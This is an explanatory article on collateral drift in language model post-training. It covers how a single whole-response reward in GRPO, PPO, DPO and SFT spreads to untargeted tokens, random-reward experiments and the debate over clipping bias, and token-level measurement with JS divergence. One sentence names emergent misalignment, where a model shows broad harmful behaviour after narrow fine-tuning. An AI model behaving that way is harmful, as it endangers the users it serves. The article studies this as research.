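# Collateral Drift from Whole-Response Rewards in Language Model Training

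## How one score for a response reaches every token

Collateral drift is a change that training makes to a language model's predictions where nobody intended one. It arises easily when developers train on a whole-response reward, meaning a single score or preference for a complete response. The person or program judging the response may have based the score on one sentence, number or tag, but the training algorithm receives only the score and, in its common forms, applies it to every word. A model that has learned to state more facts correctly may therefore also pick up new stock phrases, respond differently to requests unrelated to facts, or lose some skill in other areas.

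A model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), and developers then shape it into a usable assistant (post-training). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given responses. Preference fine-tuning moves it toward the responses people prefer, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check, for example, whether a mathematical answer is right. The last two methods normally give each response a single score.

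### Tokens, log-probabilities and a running example

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model reads the prompt and the response so far, then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until the response ends. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which here means this probability distribution over next tokens.

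The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward, so practitioners work with logarithms. A token's log-probability is 0 if the token was certain, about −0.7 if it had an even chance, and about −4.6 if it had one chance in a hundred. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

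$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ stands for its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Every token contributes one term, so any method that tries to make a response more likely acts on all of its tokens at once.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model produces two responses. A fact-checker compares only the city each one names.

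| Part | Response A | Response B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opener | Certainly! | Sure! | untargeted |
| Frame | The capital of Australia is | The capital of Australia is | untargeted |
| Fact | Canberra | Sydney | judged span |
| Ending | full stop | full stop | untargeted |

The judged span is the part of a response that determined the verdict. All tokens outside it are untargeted tokens. The opener is realistic. Lambert lists "Certainly!..." among the stock phrases of early chat models whose training had pushed them too far toward a score, and adds that researchers do not yet know which training errors produce such failures.

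The judged span can be a tiny share of the response. *Euston* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model not to go along with users' false mathematics. The model gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label, and the response leading up to that answer can be up to 16,384 tokens long. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports typical responses of about 500 tokens for school arithmetic and an average of about 23,000 for one reasoning model on competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely exceed 100,000.

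Human raters are also selective. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they typically respond to sentences or other units of meaning, judging whether a claim is correct, a refusal is appropriate, or the tone is safe.

### From a verdict to a score

A checking program yields a number directly. Human verdicts mostly arrive as comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses and picks one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each response a score $r$, so that the scores reproduce the choices:

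$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means about an 88% chance of winning. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the network computes one score from its internal state at the end of the response. That score does not show which words decided the comparison.

The score can also reflect more than the developers intended. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, in which longer answers look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. If annotators favoured length or a cheerful opener, that feature was part of the judged span, and the reward directly encouraged it, even if the developers didn't want it. This is a fault in the reward rather than collateral drift, which concerns tokens that played no part in the verdict.

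### One advantage for all tokens

For any token, the gradient of its log-probability, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that the token becomes more likely in its context. A policy-gradient method takes this direction for each token the model wrote and multiplies it by a number that expresses how well the response did:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

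The multiplier $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better a response scored than a baseline such as the average. *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, starts from the same interpretation of the formula. A positive advantage raises the token's probability, a negative one lowers it, and when the advantage is zero the token contributes nothing to the update. $A$ has no index $t$, so "Certainly" and "Canberra" receive the same multiplier.

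A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples several responses to one prompt and scores each. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's final number as its advantage.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the uniformity from the set-up. The reward comes only at the end of the response and is not discounted for distance, so the reward still to come is the same at every token. The baseline, which is the group average, is also the same at every token, and so is the difference between the two. When a response succeeds because of one good step in the middle, training therefore reinforces its "irrelevant preamble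 and filler" as strongly as the step itself.

In an example group of four answers to the question about Australia, each opener counts as a single token and an answer with the right city scores 1. The average score and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every advantage is +1 or −1.

| Response | Score | Advantage | Effect on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly … Canberra | 1 | +1 | raises "Certainly" |
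| Certainly … Canberra | 1 | +1 | raises "Certainly" |
| Certainly … Sydney | 0 | −1 | lowers "Certainly" |
| Sure … Sydney | 0 | −1 | lowers "Sure" |

The pushes add up to +1 for "Certainly" and −1 for "Sure", so the update favours "Certainly" even though the fact-checker did not assess the openers. If each opener had come with one right and one wrong answer, the pushes would have cancelled. Sampling accidents like this one tend to even out over many groups, but a lasting correlation between an opener and correct answers does not. If all four answers had named Canberra, every advantage would have been zero and the group would have contributed nothing to the update.

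The same advantage multiplies every token's gradient, but it changes some tokens more than others. When a token is already almost certain, as "of" is after "The capital", its log-probability can hardly rise and its gradient is close to zero. The opener could be any of several good options, so the same advantage changes its probability much more, which leaves stylistic choices more exposed to drift than grammar.

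A penalty also reaches every token in a response. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call (a structured request from a model to outside software) in which every argument is correct but a required tag is missing. The penalty for the bad format applies equally to the correct arguments.

Real implementations modify the plain formula. GRPO and its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), clip the update, so once a token's probability has moved past a set limit in the desired direction, that token stops receiving a gradient until the next batch. Standard GRPO also averages over the length of each response, which weights tokens equally within a response but gives tokens in shorter responses more weight. In Lambert's worked example, each token of a four-token response gets a gradient of 0.25, and each token of a seven-token response gets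 0.14.

PPO is a more serious exception because it trains an additional network to predict the remaining reward at every position, so its advantages differ from token to token. This is one attempt at credit assignment, the problem of deciding which tokens raised or lowered the reward. Zhang says it is debated how good these predictions are for language models, and calls the single shared advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses.

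### Preference pairs and imitation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model. It compares the model being trained with a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. For each response, DPO computes how much the log-probability has changed relative to the reference model, and training widens the gap between the chosen response's change and the rejected one's. The update raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, and it is stronger when the model still ranks the rejected response above the chosen one.

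Both quantities are sums over whole responses. If an annotator chose "Certainly … Canberra" over "Sure … Sydney" because of the city, DPO also raises the probability of "Certainly" relative to "Sure". It pushes the probability of shared words up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one.

SFT does not use an advantage or a rejected response, but it also trains on every token of the text it imitates. All these methods ordinarily use one token mask, a rule that removes or reduces the contribution of selected tokens to the training loss. This mask removes the prompt, because the model should not learn to write the user's question, but keeps every token of the response, including the opener.

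### What the KL penalty is for

A model arrives at this stage with many abilities already in place, and a strong optimizer can damage them while it chases the reward. The usual safeguard is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The measure of movement is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of tokens $v$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)}$$

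The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model opens with "Certainly" half the time and "Sure" the other half, and the trained policy opens with "Certainly" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10%, the divergence at that position is about 0.37 nats.

The KL penalty multiplies this quantity by a strength $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward that training maximizes. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to raise the score. The penalty applies to both the judged span and the untargeted tokens, so it also limits the change the developer wants.

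Weak penalties have become more common. Lambert reports that many training set-ups for reasoning models switch the penalty off entirely. *Euston* keeps it at 0.001 and acknowledges that this leaves the policy substantial freedom to move, so it treats its test of general abilities as an essential check.

### Three different things called drift

People use the word "drift" for at least three outcomes of such training, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

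The most direct outcome is a change in the model's predictions on untargeted tokens of the same response. In the example, the policy now gives "Certainly" a probability of 90%, up from 50%. Teacher forcing reveals such changes by feeding a fixed text to the old and new models and comparing their predictions at each position. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) makes this comparison between a 32-billion-parameter model and models trained from it with reinforcement learning, using texts that the trained models wrote.

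Training on one prompt can change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. An update that makes "Certainly" more likely before a fact about Australia may also make it more likely at the start of a condolence letter. Such changes can be harmless, irritating or dangerous. The most serious is emergent misalignment, in which a model shows broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

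Lost capability means that a model can no longer do something it used to do, or does it less well. Forgetting is the general term for losing an earlier ability during later training. An alignment tax is the capability lost through training meant to make a model better behaved. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, its scores fell on public language benchmarks, and the developers mixed pretraining text back into the training to recover the lost performance. Training does not always cause such losses. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an open model that kept its abilities across a broad set of tests after reinforcement learning on mathematics prompts alone.

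Collateral drift and loss of ability need separate tests. A model can change its openers everywhere without losing any ability, and it can lose an ability because of the change its developers intended rather than because of collateral drift.

Anyone who runs such training, or has to judge its result, wants the model to answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney" with as little of all three as possible. Freezing every token outside the judged span would not achieve this, because a model that works out its answer step by step may have to change some of those steps to get the fact right.

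## Which tokens should change, and why others change too

Improving the answer may require changing some untargeted tokens, such as intermediate steps, so a developer needs to know which tokens affect the score. For training with a KL penalty, a short derivation shows exactly which ones do.

### The best policy, one token at a time

Such training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting the penalty:

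$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The divergence here compares distributions over complete responses. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) points out that it equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token position. The penalty on a response is therefore a sum of per-token penalties, and the problem can be solved one position at a time, starting from the last.

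Let $s$ be the prompt plus the response so far, and let $V(s)$ be the best result obtainable from there, meaning expected reward minus all the charges still to come. For a finished response, $V$ is simply the reward. One token earlier, the policy must pick probabilities for the next token $a$, which leads to the longer text $sa$. It should maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[V(sa) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right]$$

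The solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(sa) - V(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{V(sa)/\beta}$$

The second equation makes the new probabilities sum to 1. To check the solution, we can use it to rewrite the expression above as $V(s)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. A divergence is never negative, so the maximum is $V(s)$, and only $\pi^*$ reaches it. Brown and colleagues give the same pair of equations in different notation.

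The second equation also shows that $e^{V/\beta}$ at any position is the reference model's average of the same quantity one token later. Applying this repeatedly until the response ends gives

$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\right]$$

The average is taken over all the ways the reference model might complete the response. When $\beta$ is large, $V$ is close to the average reward. As $\beta$ shrinks, $V$ approaches the highest reward any of these completions could receive.

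So training should multiply each token's probability by $e^{\Delta V/\beta}$, where $\Delta V$ is the change in $V$ that the token causes. If a token leaves $V$ unchanged, this factor is $e^0 = 1$, and the token's probability should stay the same.

With a reward of 0 or 1, $V$ depends only on the reference model's chance of success from that point on. Steps of working that raise this chance should become more common and those that lower it rarer, even though nobody judged the steps themselves. With graded rewards, $V$ also depends on the spread of the rewards, so two openers that lead to the same average reward can have different values if one leads to more variable rewards.

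### The opener in the worked example

Suppose the reference model opens with "Certainly" half the time and "Sure" the other half, and names Canberra 60% of the time after either opener. Then $V = \beta\log(0.4 + 0.6\,e^{1/\beta})$ both before the opener and after either one, so the best policy keeps both openers at 50% for every value of $\beta$ and changes only the probabilities for the city. The optimal probability of "Canberra" is 80% at $\beta = 1$, 92% at $\beta = 0.5$ and above 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

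A policy-gradient method without a KL penalty also leaves the opener alone on average. Let $\bar r$ be the expected reward, which is the same after each opener, and let $b$ be the baseline. The expected gradient from the opener's position is then

$$(\bar r - b)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = (\bar r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. For a score of 0 or 1, the conclusion also holds when GRPO subtracts the group baseline and divides by the standard deviation. If a right answer is equally likely after either opener, a response's advantage does not depend on its opener and still averages to zero.

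This argument holds at any opener probability. If "Certainly" has reached 90%, the expected gradient is still zero, so nothing brings it back to 50%. A KL penalty does pull it back, and that is the main difference the penalty makes for a token with no effect on the score.

### What four samples do

The average over all possible samples is zero, but each update uses only a few of them. We can reuse the four answers from the earlier GRPO example, this time subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A token's logit is the raw score the network gives it before converting scores into probabilities. When a response contains "Certainly", the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logit of "Certainly" is 1 minus that token's probability, or +0.5. When it contains "Sure" instead, the gradient is −0.5.

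| Response | Score minus mean | Gradient on the logit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly … Canberra | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Certainly … Canberra | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Sure … Sydney | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| Certainly … Sydney | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Average | | | +0.125 |

The opener "Certainly" contributed nothing to the reward, yet its logit gets a push of +0.125, and the logit of "Sure" gets −0.125. With a step size of 1, these two changes would raise the probability of "Certainly" from 50% to 56%. In the same group, the logit of "Canberra" gets +0.25, only twice as much as the opener's.

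This group is ordinary. Over many random groups of four, the push on the opener averages zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11. The standard deviation falls to about 0.06 with groups of 16 responses, and to about 0.005 when those groups are also averaged over 128 prompts with the same choice of opener. The expected push on "Canberra" stays near 0.2 in all these cases. Large batches therefore average out most of the random push on common choices, but much less of it on a wording that comes up in only one or two prompts of a batch.

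Early tokens are especially exposed to random variation in the final score. Chen and colleagues show in *S2T-RLHF* that an early token's advantage varies with the final score unless the baseline predicts that score well. In the example, all the random variation in the score comes from the choice of city, several tokens after the opener.

### A small bonus for the opener

Suppose the score is 0.05 higher whenever the response starts with "Certainly". This opener raises $V$ by 0.05 compared with "Sure", so the odds in its favour become $e^{0.05/\beta}$ to 1. Its optimal probability is 0.73 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.993 at $\beta = 0.01$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for *Euston*, a bonus of 0.005 would be enough to reach 0.993. These probabilities are the end points of training, and a short run may stop well before reaching them.

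An opener can also be associated with a higher score without earning a bonus itself. Suppose instead that the reference model names Canberra 65% of the time after "Certainly" and 60% after "Sure". The expected score is again 0.05 higher after "Certainly", and the expected first push on its logit is the same as with a direct bonus, about +0.0125, but the final policies are very different. As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers, in which "Certainly" has a share of 0.65/1.25, or 52%. Once the model names the right city after either opener, the choice of opener no longer affects the score. A direct bonus still raises the score when every answer is correct, so it can turn a slight preference for an opener into near-constant use.

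### Four sources of drift

The examples point to four reasons why an untargeted token may move. They call for different remedies, so it helps to keep them apart.

**Reward attached to incidental features.** The reward is higher for responses with a certain opener, length or layout, as with verbosity bias. Strictly, this is the fault in the reward described earlier, but its effect on the trained model can look like collateral drift. Larger batches do not help, because they only make the estimate of the unwanted preference more precise.

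**Sampling noise** could explain the change if the opener happened to appear in the better-scoring responses of a group. Across runs with different random seeds, the opener should then become more common in some and less common in others, and these changes should be smaller with more samples per update. The same mechanism can give positive credit to a mistaken step in a response that ends well.

**Asymmetries of the optimizer.** The zero-gradient argument applies to the plain policy gradient. Practical algorithms also clip updates, rescale advantages and average over lengths, which can favour some tokens even when the reward does not. When this happens, the optimizer pushes the model in a consistent direction, and a better reward model would not remove that push.

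**Parameters shared between contexts.** The derivation treats the probabilities in each context as if the policy could set them separately, which a network with shared parameters cannot do. After a small step of size $\eta$ on token $a$ in context $s$, the log-probability of another token $b$ in another context $s'$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(b \mid s')$$

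The dot product measures how much the two gradients overlap. When it is zero, the second token's probability does not change. Otherwise, even a perfectly accurate update on "Canberra" changes the probabilities of other words, including words in responses to unrelated prompts and, in preference training, words that the chosen and rejected responses share. More samples do not remove this effect, because the intended update causes it.

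### Random rewards as a test

Researchers can make the reward independent of the response by setting it with a coin toss. No token can then change the chance of a high score, so $V$ is the same everywhere and the optimal policy under any KL penalty is the reference model. Without a penalty, all policies are equally good and the expected policy gradient is zero for every token. Any change that is consistent across seeds must come from the optimizer, while any change that varies by seed suggests noise. Shared parameters can spread both kinds of change to other contexts.

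*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this set-up famous. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on problems from the DeepScaleR collection, with rewards decided by coin flips. The training used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and no KL penalty. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. After 300 steps, its score had risen almost as much as many people would expect from real feedback.

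| Responses that earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Answer matching the majority of 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Answer matching a known wrong label | 24.1 |
| Any response, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any response with a boxed expression | 13.8 |

The probability of a reward hardly affected the final result unless it was zero, in which case the model did not change. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, the model gained 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.001, about 98% of groups contained no reward and contributed nothing to the update.

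Versions of Llama (from Meta) and OLMo2 (from the Allen Institute for AI) mostly stayed flat or got worse when trained with coin flips and other uninformative rewards. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions are newer than the model.

The change in the model's habits is the more direct evidence of drift. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained Python code, although the model could not run it and wrote down the output it expected. Under random rewards, which did not favour code, this share rose gradually to as much as 95.6%. The habit happened to be a good one for this model, which was right on 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and on 28.0% when it did not.

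Shao and colleagues also tested whether the habit itself affects accuracy. Without further training, they made each model begin its answer with a sentence announcing that it would use Python. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, recovering 15 of the 21.4 points. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. A drift toward code that helps one model would therefore make another much less accurate.

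This also limits what the gain shows about ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who examined the baselines behind several reported improvements, argue that a trained model should at least beat few-shot prompting, which puts some worked examples before the question and requires no training. Shao and colleagues found their main model so sensitive to its prompt that meaningless placeholder text could sometimes raise its initial score. Even if prompting could produce the same gain, the result would still be useful for studying drift, because the frequency of code changed during training.

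### How clipping can favour familiar tokens

Shao and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from GRPO's clipping. GRPO samples a batch of responses and then makes several updates on it. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. With the usual clip setting of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

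With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally strong on average, and $\mu$ stands for the average contribution of each side. Between 0.8 and 1.2 they cancel. Outside this range, clipping switches off one side and leaves the other:

$$\text{average push} = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

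Clipping pushes every token back toward an allowed range, but that range is wider for more probable tokens. A token with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up, after it falls below 0.68. A token at 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. Over many batches, the argument goes, unlikely tokens keep reaching their limits while likely ones are free to rise, and the model concentrates on what it already tended to write.

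A model that begins with "Certainly" 85% of the time could come to use it even more often without being rewarded for doing so. If the model used each opener 50% of the time, the limits would be 40% and 60% for both, and neither would have an advantage.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, enlarged the batch for each update, or sampled fewer responses at a time. The last two methods left only one update per batch of samples. With clipping, the average probability of the sampled tokens and the frequency of code both rose during training. Without it, average token probability stayed roughly constant and accuracy did not reliably improve. However, runs with clipping switched off in the code varied enormously, and some seeds still reached high accuracy. The runs with altered batches were steadier but made only an eighth as many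 updates, so they had less opportunity to drift.

Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping bias as the explanation and stress that the result depends on the model's existing habits.

### Objections to the clipping account

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) question whether random rewards improve models at all. They point out that the true gradient is exactly zero under random rewards, and they use these rewards to check the algorithms. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset and compared PPO and GRPO with RLOO and REBEL, two methods that stay closer to the true policy gradient. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group, and REBEL fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward.

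Under random rewards, performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which improved it only when rewards were correct. Performance changed dramatically with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model under one seed but made it worse under another, which suggests that the algorithm turned noise into large changes and does not support a general benefit.

Oertell and colleagues also built a problem with only two choices, both equally good on average, to rule out causes specific to language models. A plain policy-gradient method showed no preference, while GRPO drifted toward whichever choice had been more likely at the start. The problem contains no memorized answers or reasoning habits, so this asymmetry comes from the optimizer. The experiment does not separate the effect of clipping from the effects of GRPO's other departures from the plain gradient, such as dividing by the standard deviation.

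In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *S2T-RLHF*) agree that clipping changes the model but deny that it explains better scores. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with coin-flip rewards, following the settings of *Spurious Rewards*, and ran several trials with and without clipping. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, roughly the opposite of the earlier finding.

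They also found that clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average in these runs, and never more than 0.2%. From this rate, they calculate that for responses of 4,096 tokens, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that the correction is too small to provide a useful learning signal.

The size comparison is weaker evidence than the training runs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero, so over $n$ independent updates it accumulates roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while a steady bias accumulates in proportion to $n$. A bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would therefore match the accumulated noise after about 300 updates, which is well within the length of these experiments. The ratio does not measure how much of the clipping correction points in a steady direction.

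Chen and colleagues find that clipping has a consistent effect on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over different responses. Under random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so greater certainty did not produce the gains. When they trained the same model on harder problems from past AIME competitions, accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. In another of their runs, the model ended up confident but no better at the task.

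Entropy can change even when the expected gradient is zero and there is no clipping. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for a policy with two options, small random updates lower entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability below about 82%, and raise it when the probability is higher. The 50/50 opener starts at maximum entropy, so a random step in either direction lowers it. Noise alone can therefore make a model's choices less varied, although different runs will settle on different openers.

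Turning clipping off is not a safe way to stop drift. Chen and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, with random rewards and no clipping. Over the first 100 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 climbed by 11 points to 76.6%. The gradients then exploded at about step 150, and accuracy fell sharply. With clipping, the same model improved without collapsing.

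### Why the starting model matters

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the strength of the model rather than to clipping. For a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct, they define damage as the advantage that correct responses would receive from accurate scores but lose under random ones. Its expected value is $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ and its variance is a quarter of that. With 8 correct responses out of 16, the expected damage is 4, and with 14 correct it is 1.75. Stronger models should therefore incur less damage and train more smoothly, as they did in the experiments.

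This helps explain why a strong model stays stable under random rewards, since it has less to lose, but not why it would improve. The expected damage equals the whole advantage that accurate scores would have given the correct responses, so on average random rewards give correct responses no net advantage, however strong the model is.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the samples it learns from. They took two checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after 5 billion further tokens of more carefully selected data. Each checkpoint generated a fixed set of responses. They then trained each checkpoint on each set with identical random rewards, using 16 runs of 500 updates per combination.

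| Source of responses | Checkpoint in training | Initial accuracy | Mean gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The responses and rewards were the same, so the difference between the two checkpoints must come from the models themselves, not from sample quality or the number of lucky wrong answers. Much also depends on chance. The later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average from the earlier one's responses, but one of its 16 runs gained 66.5 points.

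A second experiment by Mao and colleagues shows that, because parameters are shared, training on prompts without a solvable problem can change how a model solves real ones. They trained a somewhat later checkpoint, again with random rewards, on prompts in which random tokens replaced the mathematical question. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real test problems. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Keeping the familiar instruction was therefore enough for the training to affect performance on real problems.

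Some researchers attribute the gains on Qwen to memorized test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that uninformative rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of using general reasoning. As evidence of memorization, the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each problem, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. But Mao and colleagues also saw gains from random rewards on synthetically generated problems, so memorization cannot fully explain them. *Checking the Checkers* considers the cause unresolved and notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

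The dispute is mainly about why accuracy rises. There is much firmer evidence that training changes a model's habits even when the reward is uninformative. As a control, developers can repeat a training run with random rewards and several seeds, then compare the results with the real run. A habit that changes the same way in every random-reward run suggests the optimizer is the cause, while one that changes in different directions suggests noise. If a habit changes only under the real reward, the change may be useful, a side effect of shared parameters, or a sign that the reward favours something it should not.

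Coin flips make this control noisier than the real run, because real groups often contain only right or only wrong answers, and those groups contribute nothing. Shuffling the actual scores among the responses within each group would be a closer match. It keeps every group's mean and standard deviation but removes any connection between a response and its score.

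## Measuring drift token by token

Comparing a real training run with a shuffled-score run requires measuring how far each model has moved, preferably in a way that shows where in a response the change occurred. Teacher forcing does this by comparing the reference and trained models at every position of a fixed text.

A full measurement has five steps:

1. Collect prompts and responses, including some that have nothing to do with the training task.
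2. Mark the judged span in each response before looking at any results. If a program did the checking, this is the part it read, such as the final answer. If people did, they have to mark the words that decided their choice.
3. Run both models over every text and save their next-token distributions.
4. Compute the divergence at each position, and average it separately over the judged span and the untargeted tokens of each response.
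5. Repeat this for a control model trained on shuffled scores.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The KL divergence would do for the fourth step, but it depends on direction. When an opener's probability rises from 50% to 90%, the divergence is 0.37 nats if the trained model's probabilities weight the average and 0.51 if the reference model's do. It is also infinite when one model can produce a token that the other gives a probability of zero. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution, $p$ and $q$, with their average $m$:

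$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

It is zero for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which it reaches when the two models have no possible token in common. The example about Australia gives a feel for the scale:

| Change in probability | KL, trained from reference | JS |
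|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" from 50% to 56% | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| "Canberra" from 60% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| "Certainly" from 50% to 90% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| "Canberra" from 60% to 99.99% | 0.51 | 0.16 |

KL is still better for totals because, on text that the trained model wrote, its per-position values add up to an estimate of the whole-response divergence, which JS values do not. Totals matter because there are so many untargeted tokens. A thousand of them at 0.001 nats each contribute 1 nat, about twice the value in the last row of the table, although their average looks negligible.

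### Choices that affect the result

*Sparse but Critical* measures drift on responses from the trained model, which shows how the model differs on the text it now writes. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, use responses from the model before training. The results can differ a lot if training changed an early token. For example, if the trained model now begins with a bare answer but is measured on old responses that reason step by step, its predictions after the first token might look almost unchanged. It is safest to measure on both kinds of response.

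**Full or truncated distributions.** Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens. With a top-p setting of 0.7, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 70%, drops the others and rescales. *Sparse but Critical* mostly compares distributions truncated in this way, because they match what the models could write. But truncation can hide or exaggerate a change. If "Certainly" rises from 75% to 99%, both models truncate to "Certainly" alone and the JS divergence is zero, compared with 0.08 for the full distributions. If it rises from 69% to 71%, the reference model keeps both openers while the trained model keeps one, and the divergence is 0.12. Full distributions are therefore the better default for measuring drift, although the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, which ran the study, found the same overall pattern with estimates of them.

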